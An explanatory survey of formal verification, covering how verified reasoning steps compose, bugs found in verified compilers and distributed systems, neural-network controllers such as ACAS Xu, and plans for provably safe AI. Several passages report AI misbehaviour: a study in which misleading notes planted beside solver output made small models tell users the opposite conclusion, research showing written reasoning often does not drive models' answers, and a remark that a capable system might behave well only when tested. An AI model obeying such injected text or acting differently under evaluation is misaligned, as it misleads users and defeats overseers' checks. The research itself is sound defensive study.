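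## Do verified steps add up to a verified answer?

If a checker has confirmed every step of an argument, the conclusion follows from the premises, provided that each step rests only on the shared premises and earlier steps, and that all the formulas use the same vocabulary. Whenever the premises are all true, the first step is true because they entail it. The second step is then true because the premises and the first step entail it, and so on to the conclusion.

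*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to worked solutions for a textbook of mathematical analysis. For each intermediate statement in a solution, the software creates a separate task to prove it from the facts available so far, then adds the statement to the facts available for later tasks. Proving every task verifies the whole solution. Provers can work on the tasks in any order because the software creates them all without needing earlier proofs. But if a proof is missing, every later step that uses the unproved statement remains conditional on it.

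### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers use a more general form of this rule, called assume-guarantee reasoning, to combine programs, controllers and other components. Each component has a contract (A, G), where A is an assumption about what the component receives and G is a guarantee about what it produces. According to *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), a state of the system satisfies the contract if A is false in it or G is true. A component therefore meets its contract whenever its assumption is false, whatever it produces. For a reasoning step, A consists of the statements the step relies on, and G is its conclusion.

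Suppose a sorting function is guaranteed to return a list in ascending order, and a binary search requires a list in that order. The sorter's output meets the search's requirement, so together they can find an item in any list. If the sorter were guaranteed to return descending order instead, both functions would still meet their contracts, but the search could miss the item.

*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives a formula for the assumption that remains when two components with contracts (A, G) and (A′, G′) are joined. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", it is:

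(A ∧ A′) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′)

The sorter accepts every list, so A is always true, and the formula reduces to A′ ∨ ¬G, which means "if G, then A′". When the sorter guarantees ascending order, G and A′ are the same, so the pair needs no further assumption. When it guarantees descending order, the formula holds only for lists whose numbers are all equal.

The order of reasoning matters too. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that the simplest rule for joining two components does not support circular reasoning. For example, given x = y, one step might infer x ≥ 0 from y ≥ 0, and another might infer y ≥ 0 from x ≥ 0. Both inferences are valid, but x and y could both be −1. A checker for written reasoning must therefore reject any step that relies on itself or on a later step.

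Components that run continuously need stronger contracts. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) verifies protocols one component at a time. At every moment, a component may rely on its assumption but must also keep its guarantee. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) suggested in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that designers could verify AI systems similarly, by combining guarantees about modules according to how the modules connect.

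### One word with two meanings

Suppose that Charlie is 40. A question contains the sentence "Charlie is Bob's child", and a benefits rule states that "a child qualifies", where "child" means a person under 21. A language model that translates each sentence separately might write:

- Child(charlie)
- ∀x: Child(x) → Qualifies(x)

Each formula reasonably translates its sentence and could pass a check on its own. But Child means "offspring" in one and "person under 21" in the other. A solver only matches the names, so it derives Qualifies(charlie). With separate names, such as OffspringOf(charlie, bob) and Under21(charlie), the conclusion would no longer follow. The formulas in VeriCoT's benefits example avoid this problem by using Parent for the family relation and a number for the age limit.

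A consistency test would not necessarily help, because the two formulas above can both be true. The solver would detect a conflict if the formulas also stated that Charlie is 40 and that every Child is under 21, but someone would have to write that definition down first.

The opposite mistake, using two names for one concept, usually blocks a valid inference. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) gives an example about a turkey named Tom, where the premises rule out one type of wild turkey after another. One translation did not link its predicate for turkey types to its predicate for wild turkeys, so the solver could not reach the answer. A translation with consistent names led to the correct inference. This mistake is less dangerous because it reduces coverage but does not let a false conclusion through. Reusing existing names, as VeriCoT does, helps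 to prevent it, but can make using one name for two concepts, as with "child", more likely.

### Premises that clash only when joined

Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, and two premises can contradict each other even if each looks fine alone. If each step cites only one of the two, the conflict can go unnoticed until the last stage.

The system in *Prove What You Can* has such a stage. After the system has checked a model's steps separately, if the model's answer was "uncertain", a theorem prover tries to prove the claim from all the original premises plus the verified steps, and then tries to prove the claim's negation. This helped because models had often derived the right facts but stopped before the conclusion. On ProverQA, a set of puzzles that need six to nine steps, the stage raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 78.8%. Across four sets of puzzles and five models,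 it corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong.

However, contradictory premises caused 41 of the prover's 52 wrong labels, some of which replaced answers that were already wrong. Another 28 labels were correct despite also resting on contradictory premises. The prover tries the claim before its negation, so a contradiction tends to produce the answer "true", which is sometimes right by luck.

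Simple tests can reveal contradictory premises. If a solver can prove both a claim and its negation, the premises must be inconsistent. A small model described in *Sequent-Prover* (2026) recognized this pattern and confirmed it by giving Z3 the premises alone. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests Lean proofs by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The developers added this test after a translated theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics, was judged faithful despite having two contradictory assumptions. One concerned the completeness of a list of zeros, and the other concerned their order.

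### A right conclusion from wrong steps

FaithSieve breaks proofs into small inferences because a solver may prove a conclusion directly even when the written steps are wrong. For example, both inferences in "x is 4, so x is odd, so x is greater than 3" are invalid, because 4 is even and 1 is odd but not greater than 3. However, x = 4 entails x > 3, so a checker that tests only whether the premise entails the conclusion will pass the argument.

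Human-written arguments can have the same problem. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) checked 386 arguments that people had written for a collection of logic puzzles. The premises entailed the required conclusion in all 386, but only 202 (52.3%) passed when Z3 tested whether each step followed from the statements that step cited.

Z3 rejected 230 steps, but 191 of these followed from the full set of premises and failed only because the writer hadn't cited every premise needed. In one, the writer concluded that some German politician had belonged to two parliaments, citing the premise about Heinrich Schmidt's memberships but not the one stating that he was a German politician. Ansari and Liza attributed 21 of the other 39 rejections to human reasoning errors, 11 to mistranslation and 7 to errors in the dataset's own formulas.

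One of the reasoning errors concerned the Harry Styles song "As It Was". One premise was that the song was not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it was neither, which doesn't follow because the premise would also be true if just one of the two descriptions fit the song.

AI-written reasoning also reaches correct answers through wrong steps. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied texts, 49.5% of the reasoning chains with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. Sometimes the model had used a fact from its training instead of the text. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, but the argument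 failed substantively in only two of those 24.

Checking the final answer is a poor substitute for checking the steps. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to look for errors in solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the correct answer helped the models notice errors in solutions with a wrong final answer. There was no evidence that it helped with the 24 solutions that contained an error but still reached the correct answer.

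### How translation errors accumulate

If a translator renders each step faithfully with probability p, and its errors are independent, it renders all n steps faithfully with probability pⁿ:

| Steps | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

To reach 0.95 for a whole argument of 20 steps, the translator would need a rate of about 0.997 per step.

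Errors in different steps are often not independent. The steps of an argument share predicates, so one bad definition can affect every step that uses it. The same model also tends to repeat its mistakes, such as the misreading of "either … or" that recurs in *Prove What You Can*. If errors cluster, more arguments will be free of them than the table suggests, but the affected arguments will contain several. Without assuming independence, the probability that 20 steps with a 5% error rate are all faithful could be anywhere from 0, if errors never occur together, to 0.95, if they always do. With a 1% error rate, the range is 0.80 to 0.99.

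The number of steps that must be translated faithfully also depends on the claim. Suppose a solver has proved each formula in a chain from the premises and the earlier formulas. The last formula then follows from the premises, even if the formulas in between mistranslate their English sentences. Trusting the final answer therefore requires faithful translations of only the premises and the conclusion, but claiming that the *written argument* is valid requires a faithful translation of every step.

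A solver can pass a written argument that has a gap if an intermediate formula is stronger than the sentence it translates. For example, if the sentence is "A or B" and the formula is just "A", a later step may use A, which the sentence does not establish. Ansari and Liza reviewed 50 steps that had passed and judged 46 of the translations faithful and three too strong.

A premise that is too strong is more harmful, because nobody has proved it and the final answer may depend on it. This matters especially for systems like VeriCoT that add premises as they go, because their longer arguments tend to have more premises that could be wrong.

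### Proving steps and proving whole exercises

Xie and colleagues used their software to turn solutions to 3,015 exercises into 26,116 local tasks, with a median of seven per exercise. A chained inequality such as a < b < c becomes three tasks: a < b, b < c and a < c. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the tasks into Lean, several language models reviewed the translations, and people settled any that a model had flagged. Every task comes with a proof that Lean has accepted.

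To compare models, the researchers selected 280 tasks, each from a different exercise, and also asked the models to prove the 280 complete exercises. Each model had eight attempts at each task and each exercise:

| Model | Steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.86% | 21.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.86% | 13.93% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.07% | 8.93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.50% | 5.00% |
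| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 39.29% | 7.14% |

The two leading models each proved 246 of the 280 steps, but GPT-5.6 Sol proved 60 whole exercises and Claude Opus 4.8 proved only 39. Goedel-Prover, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, proved far fewer steps than DeepSeek V4 Pro but slightly more whole exercises. A model's score on separate steps is therefore a poor guide to how well it can write a complete proof.

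This doesn't mean that verified steps fail to add up to a verified answer, because the two tasks differ in more than length. For a step, the model receives all the facts that the textbook solution had established by that point, whether or not it could have proved them itself. For a whole exercise, it gets only the original premises and has to find the intermediate facts itself. It also has to fit the entire proof into the same 8,192-token limit. Xie and colleagues warn against treating the step task as an easier version of the same problem.

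Some of the drop would occur even if the model received every intermediate fact. If a model had an independent 0.8786 probability of proving each step, it would prove all the steps of a nine-step exercise about 31% of the time. The 280 tasks include only one step from each exercise, so they can't be used to measure how often the model proves every step.

A model can also prove an exercise even when it can't prove all of the textbook's steps. On the full benchmark, Goedel-Prover proved 4.28% of the exercises. For those exercises, it proved an average of only 75% of the steps.

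### Reporting the solver's result

Even when every step and every translation is right, the user can still read a wrong answer, because a language model often writes the final sentence and the solver's certificate covers only the formula. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested whether five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters would report verified results correctly. The results were the solver Z3's answers on whether small logical formulas could be true, and the researchers confirmed each answer with a separate check.

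With neutral prompts, four models reported Z3's results without error, and Llama 3.1 reversed the result in 4 of 240 cases. The researchers then added misleading text, either inside the formula or in a note beside it. For example, Z3 correctly finds that "x or y, and not x, and not y" can never be true, but a note might say that this result came from an outdated version of the problem and that the formula can be true.

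With such text present, the models gave the user the wrong conclusion in 61% of cases. The rate ranged from 28% for Qwen 2.5 to 91% for gpt-oss-20b. In more than half of the wrong cases, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then stated the opposite conclusion. A monitor that checks only whether the model quoted the verdict correctly would miss those errors.

Warning the models that formulas and notes were untrusted reduced the error rate to 14%, but the rate was 43% for a note designed to get around the warning. These rates come from small models and artificial attacks, so they are a poor guide to how often the leading models would fail. Whatever the rates, ordinary software can prevent these errors by printing the answer directly when the verdict determines it, as it does for a yes-or-no question. This is harder for a long explanation, where a model has to choose the words.

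### Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

Even if a proof shows that the written steps entail the answer, the model may not have used those steps to reach it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes reasoning in which the prompt influences the answer through the written text from reasoning in which the prompt influences the answer directly and the text has no effect.

Changing a written step can show whether the answer depends on it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly. They inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics, but 40.9% of the time on a set of hard reasoning tasks. In most of the mathematics cases, it appeared to ignore the altered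 step without comment. The answer thus depended much more on the written steps when the task was hard for the model.

Cutting the reasoning short gives similar results. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three open models after each sentence and forced them to answer. They kept only cases where the reasoning had greatly changed the model's confidence. Often a single sentence moved the model to its final answer, and the text after it had little effect. Gemma 4 typically reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. On competition mathematics, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs when the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers after this point, compared with 61% when they altered a fifth of the numbers before it.

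These later sentences often look like careful checking, so a reader cannot easily tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two similar sentences, both about whether the model had made an error. One had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Some of the evidence comes from larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from the models' internal activity well before the text revealed them, especially on easy factual questions. Harder questions showed more genuine reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. When they changed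 the decision by altering the model's internal activity, the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

If the premises entail that Charlie qualifies, the proof holds even if the model's answer of "yes" was fixed before it wrote anything. But the proof does not show that the model applied the age limit, so it gives no basis for predicting the model's answer for a 40-year-old applicant.

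## What can fail when a verified component is deployed?

A deployed component's proof relies on assumptions about the software that supplies its inputs, the machine it runs on and the changing environment it acts on. The best evidence about which assumptions fail comes from researchers' years of looking for bugs in verified software.

### The input data

The proof that Charlie qualifies for benefits starts from a birth year of 2005. If a clerk typed 2005 instead of 1985, every step would still pass the check, and Charlie would get the benefit despite being in their late thirties.

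According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses data from a transponder and from sensors such as radar, infrared detectors and cameras to compute the inputs to its networks. A proof about a network covers the advisory it gives for those inputs. If the radar places the other aircraft a mile too far away, the network may give an advisory that suits the reported distance but not the actual one.

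It is hard even to specify the correct output of a network that processes camera images. Suppose the network must report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one. The image is a grid of numbers, so the specification needs a formula that picks out the grids that show a pedestrian. Real pedestrians may be half hidden behind a van or carrying a large box, while a person on a poster shouldn't count. A formula that handled all such cases would itself be a pedestrian detector, and checking it would require another definition of a pedestrian. Using labeled photographs avoids the need for a formula, but a proof then covers only those photographs and images very close to them.

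Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. This requirement involves neither pedestrians nor machine learning, so it is much easier to write down. But the vehicle has to measure the distance with its own sensors, so a proof still has to assume that the sensors detect every object.

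### The surrounding code

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its optimizations preserve the meaning of the program being compiled. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ordinary compilers using Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

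CompCert also had bugs, including six in the front end, which reads the C code and was not verified. One of the six affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in parentheses is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should always give 1, but the compiled program returned 0.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of PowerPC processors. One PowerPC instruction stores a number in only 16 bits, but the model did not limit the number's size. CompCert could therefore generate the instruction with −44,432, which does not fit. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected it.

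Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert, despite using about six years of processor time, while every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding part. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proofs to cover more of that code.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert. None were in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes a subtler case, in which the formal model of two instructions omitted that they overwrite certain registers (the processor's small storage cells).

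#### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are verified research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers. The researchers read the code and simulated faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

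| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected each client request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when only part of it did |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in one of Chapar's example clients could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |

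Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. Some also produced wrong answers. For instance, Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not stop clients from putting line breaks inside a command. A client could therefore insert an extra command, which made the server answer later requests with the wrong values.

Chapar's servers exchanged updates through UDP, a network protocol that can lose or repeat messages, but their algorithm assumes a reliable network. In one test, a user posted a request and another user replied to it. The network then repeated an old message, which erased the request. A third user could see the reply but not the request, an inconsistency that Chapar was supposed to prevent. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that consistency is guaranteed if the network behaves as their model describes, but UDP does not behave that way.

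IronFleet's developers disputed one of the bugs. The researchers had changed seven lines of the program to disable the part that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. A server that counted one click twice could therefore meet the specification. The developers said that they did not understand the consistency property to include handling each request exactly once, and that the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Without it, a programmer who thought the property did include exactly-once handling would have relied on a guarantee that nobody had proved.

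Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the protocols that keep the copies consistent and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Still, these results and CompCert's are good evidence that verification removes most bugs of the kind it targets from the code it covers.

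### The runtime and the hardware

A verified program also needs other software to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

Claude searched for bugs in code whose theorems and documentation had been removed so that it would not know the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzz testers in parallel for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. A 156-byte ZIP file that gave a false size for its compressed data could trigger either bug.

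One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which has no proofs. The reader didn't compare a file's stated size with its actual size, so when the stated size was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and copies the file into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. This is the same type of mistake as the one in Bloch's binary search. It was present in every version of Lean 4 until version 4.29.1, released on April 14, in which such a request causes an out-of-memory error (Lean, 2026).

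Some readers thought the post's title was unfair. In a Hacker News discussion started by bumbledraven (2026), ctmnt pointed out that the author had found no errors in the proven code. This is true, and the author calls the lack of memory errors there the remarkable result. But anyone who opens a ZIP file with lean-zip also runs the archive reader and the runtime. Another commenter in the thread, porcoda, had also found bugs in programs they had verified themselves, but said that subtle mistakes in the specification were more common than overflows.

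Programs can also run out of memory even when their logic is correct. In Verdi, a function generated automatically from verified code built a list by calling itself once for each entry. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory reserved for them and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The proof covered the contents of the list but not the memory needed to build it. Anthropic's no-crash proofs handle this problem by assuming a fixed memory budget.

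#### seL4's hardware assumptions

The proofs about seL4, the verified core of an operating system, extend further down than most. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe a system of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. On some processors, seL4's developers have also verified the compiled machine code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. Besides the assembly and start-up code mentioned earlier, the remaining assumptions include the following:

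- **Devices:** Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that they are absent or behave properly, because a faulty driver for such a device could overwrite seL4 itself.
- **Caches:** The proof assumes that seL4 correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data.
- **Timing:** The proof that secrets do not leak from one program to another does not cover timing. A program could still reveal a secret through how long it takes to do something.
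- **Physical faults:** A cosmic ray could change a value in memory.

The developers write that people have to validate such assumptions "by other means", and they review the unproved low-level code by hand. The guarantee also depends on how a user builds seL4. According to the overview of seL4's proofs, not every property is proved for every platform. *Which code is verified?*, a thread on the project's forum, explains that the chosen processor determines which files the proof covers. Someone who reads that seL4 is verified and builds it for another processor may therefore be running unverified code.

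### The environment

The standard ACAS Xu problems concern a network's output on a single run, such as whether it advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Whether the turn prevents a collision depends on how fast both aircraft are flying, how sharply they can turn and what the network advises over the following seconds. Proving that the aircraft won't collide requires a model of the whole loop, in which sensor readings lead to an advisory, the advisory changes the aircraft's path, and the new path changes the readings.

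Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed this loop under favorable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. Their method works backward from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart:

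1. Divide all possible near-collisions into cells according to position, speed, heading, the last advisory and whether the altitudes are converging. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded values for those earlier states, and keep the states in which they would have given the advisory that leads to the cell.
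4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If every search runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If a search gets back to 60,760 feet, it has found a path from a normal starting position to a near-collision. Bak and Tran found such paths within a minute. When they replayed the paths with the original networks, without rounding, the near-collisions still happened. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system told it to turn back.

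The researchers proved in about 32 minutes that the rounded system is safe if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. But that is roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour, much faster than most unmanned aircraft fly. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision when the system used the original networks. The networks are an early prototype, so these results do not show that aircraft in service are unsafe. But even after many properties of a network's output have been proved or disproved, it can remain unknown whether the system that uses the network is safe.

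Ordinary simulation would have found some of these failures but missed others. In encounters at a constant shared altitude, random simulations produced an average of about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million runs. When the vertical separation was changing, they produced only about one per 21 million runs. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports a similar problem with a controller that performed very well on average but was vulnerable to unlikely gusts of wind. Its developers discovered this only through verification.

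#### Results from the ARCH competition

The annual ARCH-COMP competition includes a category for systems in which a neural network controls a physical process. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Two of the benchmarks show how much a result can depend on the model of the environment.

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, tells a pilot to climb or descend. In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft is descending toward another one about 130 feet below and has to stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. Each advisory leaves the pilot some choice about how hard to accelerate. With the same networks, the aircraft is safe for two of the four starting speeds if the pilot always chooses the middle option, but for only one if the pilot always chooses the worst.

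Another benchmark uses a network to swing a pendulum toward upright. Three tools proved that the pendulum stays within the required angles from half a second onward, assuming the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can model only a network that updates continuously, and in its model the pendulum reaches the required angles too late. A guarantee for this controller therefore depends on the timing of the computer that runs it, and faster updates are not necessarily safer.

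These systems are also small. Every controller has at most 1,000 neurons, far fewer than many networks that tools can verify in isolation. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking benchmark, and the tools proved and disproved essentially the same properties as in 2025. Many real environments would be much harder to model. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list all the relevant variables for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. If the model allowed for every conceivable behavior of other drivers, the verifier would report many failures that could never happen.

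### Later changes

A proof applies to one exact version of a component. If developers retrain a network, or store its weights with fewer digits to save memory, they get a different function, and a robustness proof about the old one doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

If a language model wrote a verified program, replacing the model does not affect the proof, because the proof is about the program. But if someone regenerates the program with the new model or a different prompt, the result may be a different program that needs its own proof. If the new prompt asks for something else, the old specification is also out of date.

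The same distinction applies to written reasoning. If VeriCoT has proved that a formula follows from certain premises, that remains true whatever happens to the model, but the precision researchers measured for VeriCoT with one model may not hold for another.

A change to a tool can break a guarantee even if the verified component stays the same. Suppose a shop's verified program gives free delivery when an order's total is at least 100, and a payment tool supplies the total in dollars. If an update makes the tool report totals in cents, a $1 order will get free delivery. Checking the proof again would not reveal the problem, because the program still meets its specification.

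#### Verifying again after each change

When the component itself changes, the obvious remedy is to verify it again. Wilcox, Anton and colleagues (2016), who developed Verdi's proof of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, call reverification "inevitable". Their paper, *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, gives advice on organizing proofs with change in mind.

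Some projects routinely recheck proofs. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes nuclear plant control software that engineers compile with CompCert. The proof assistant Rocq checks CompCert's proof each time someone builds the compiler from source code. The engineers also avoid CompCert's unproved extensions.

Rechecking a proof is easy to automate, but repairing one that no longer works may take much more effort, although AI systems are reducing it. Systems that keep learning while in use are even harder to handle. Seshia and colleagues write that verification must either allow for their future changes or be repeated as they change. In every case, someone has to notice the change and decide whether the specification is still right. A rule that reruns verification only when the code changes would miss the payment tool's switch to cents.

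### Monitoring and testing the assumptions

Software can check some assumptions while the system runs. Seshia and colleagues recommend looking for assumptions that are enough to guarantee the required behavior and that the system can monitor efficiently. The weakest such assumptions are ideal because they hold in more situations, but designers may have to accept stronger ones that are easier to check. For the shop, a monitor could compare the tool's total with the sum of the item prices and hold the order if the two differ.

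In a physical system, the monitor can hand control to a simpler backup controller whose safety is easier to prove. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture. The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. If the brakes take effect after a delay t and then slow the car at a constant rate a, the car stops after a distance of

v × t + v²/(2a)

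A car moving at 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour) travels 15 meters during a half-second delay and another 75 meters while braking at 6 meters per second squared, so it needs 90 meters to stop. A monitor that switches to emergency braking when an obstacle is 90 meters away can prevent a collision even if the neural network driving the car outputs an absurd command.

However, this guarantee depends on how hard the car can brake. On ice, braking might fall to 2 meters per second squared, and the car would need 240 meters to stop. The sensors must also detect the obstacle and measure its distance correctly. A monitor can't directly check whether the network has missed a pedestrian, because it would need a better pedestrian detector to do so. Stopping must also be safe, but it may not be on a busy highway, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

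The ACAS Xu results show that this approach suits some assumptions better than others. An aircraft can easily check that its own speed is within the range covered by Bak and Tran's proof, but it would need another controller for slower flight, where many of the failures occurred. It also cannot check in advance that the other aircraft will fly straight. A monitor can detect a turn only after it begins, which may be too late for the backup to respond.

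Proofs about parts of a network's input range could be useful. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of ACAS Xu inputs. In 125, the network never gives a wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives specific wrong ones. The paper turns these results into contracts for verifying the whole system. A monitor could check whether the current inputs are in one of the regions and use a backup when they are not. This would help only if the regions covered most situations that arise in flight.

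#### Assurance cases

Some assumptions have to be tested before deployment. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. It can be used to distinguish claims supported by proofs from those supported by tests. For lean-zip, a proof would support the claim that decompression restores the original data, while fuzz testing would have to cover the archive reader and Lean's runtime.

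Fonseca and colleagues built a test suite called PK, which tests the specification, the verification tools and the code around the verified code, rather than the verified code itself. It repeats and reorders network messages, interrupts writes to disk and returns errors from the operating system. It also gives the verifier programs that should fail verification, and disables parts of a correct program to see whether the specification requires them. The researchers recommend concentrating on the connections between verified and unverified code, because most of the bugs they found were in a few hundred lines there.

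PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but its developers built it after finding those bugs, so this result doesn't show how many unknown ones it would catch. It misses, for example, the memory failure that occurred only when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind. An assurance case can also miss unknown problems, because it can direct testing only to the assumptions it lists. The engineers who wrote Verdi's connecting code probably did not think of "each request arrives in one piece" as an assumption and so would not have listed it.

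## Can verified parts support a safety claim about a capable AI system?

The broadest claim researchers hope to support with proofs is that a highly capable AI system will not cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan for supporting that claim.

Some researchers argue that testing alone can't support a safety claim about a capable AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A more capable system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Test results also stop applying when conditions change. For instance, a self-driving car might cover a million miles safely before human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

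### World model, specification and verifier

The plan has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails to.

The plan differs from ordinary verification mainly in scope, because the world model has to cover every future effect that matters for safety.

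Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide:

| | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
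| Verifier | Improvised tests | An automated search for failures that also examines the system's internal states | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Anthropic's no-crash proofs use a verifier near the top of this scale and a specification near the middle. Nobody has come close to the top of all three rows for a capable AI system.

### An untrusted prover and a trusted checker

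The plan does not require anyone to trust or understand the AI system. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. People could therefore let a powerful and possibly hostile system propose programs or actions, as long as each comes with a proof that a simple checker accepts. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes letting AI write "the code and proof, but not the proof-checker".

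They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. In their version:

1. People write the specification, with help from AI.
2. An AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. Tamper-resistant hardware checks the proof.
4. The hardware runs the program only if the proof is valid.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending this to physical devices. In their example, terrorists plan to use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The attack fails because the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones will not run without a proof of safety.

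They expect most of the programs deployed this way to be ordinary code, which AI would write from what a neural network has learned, because the networks themselves look too messy to verify. That is a large assumption, given how much work researchers have needed to prove anything about the accuracy of toy transformers.

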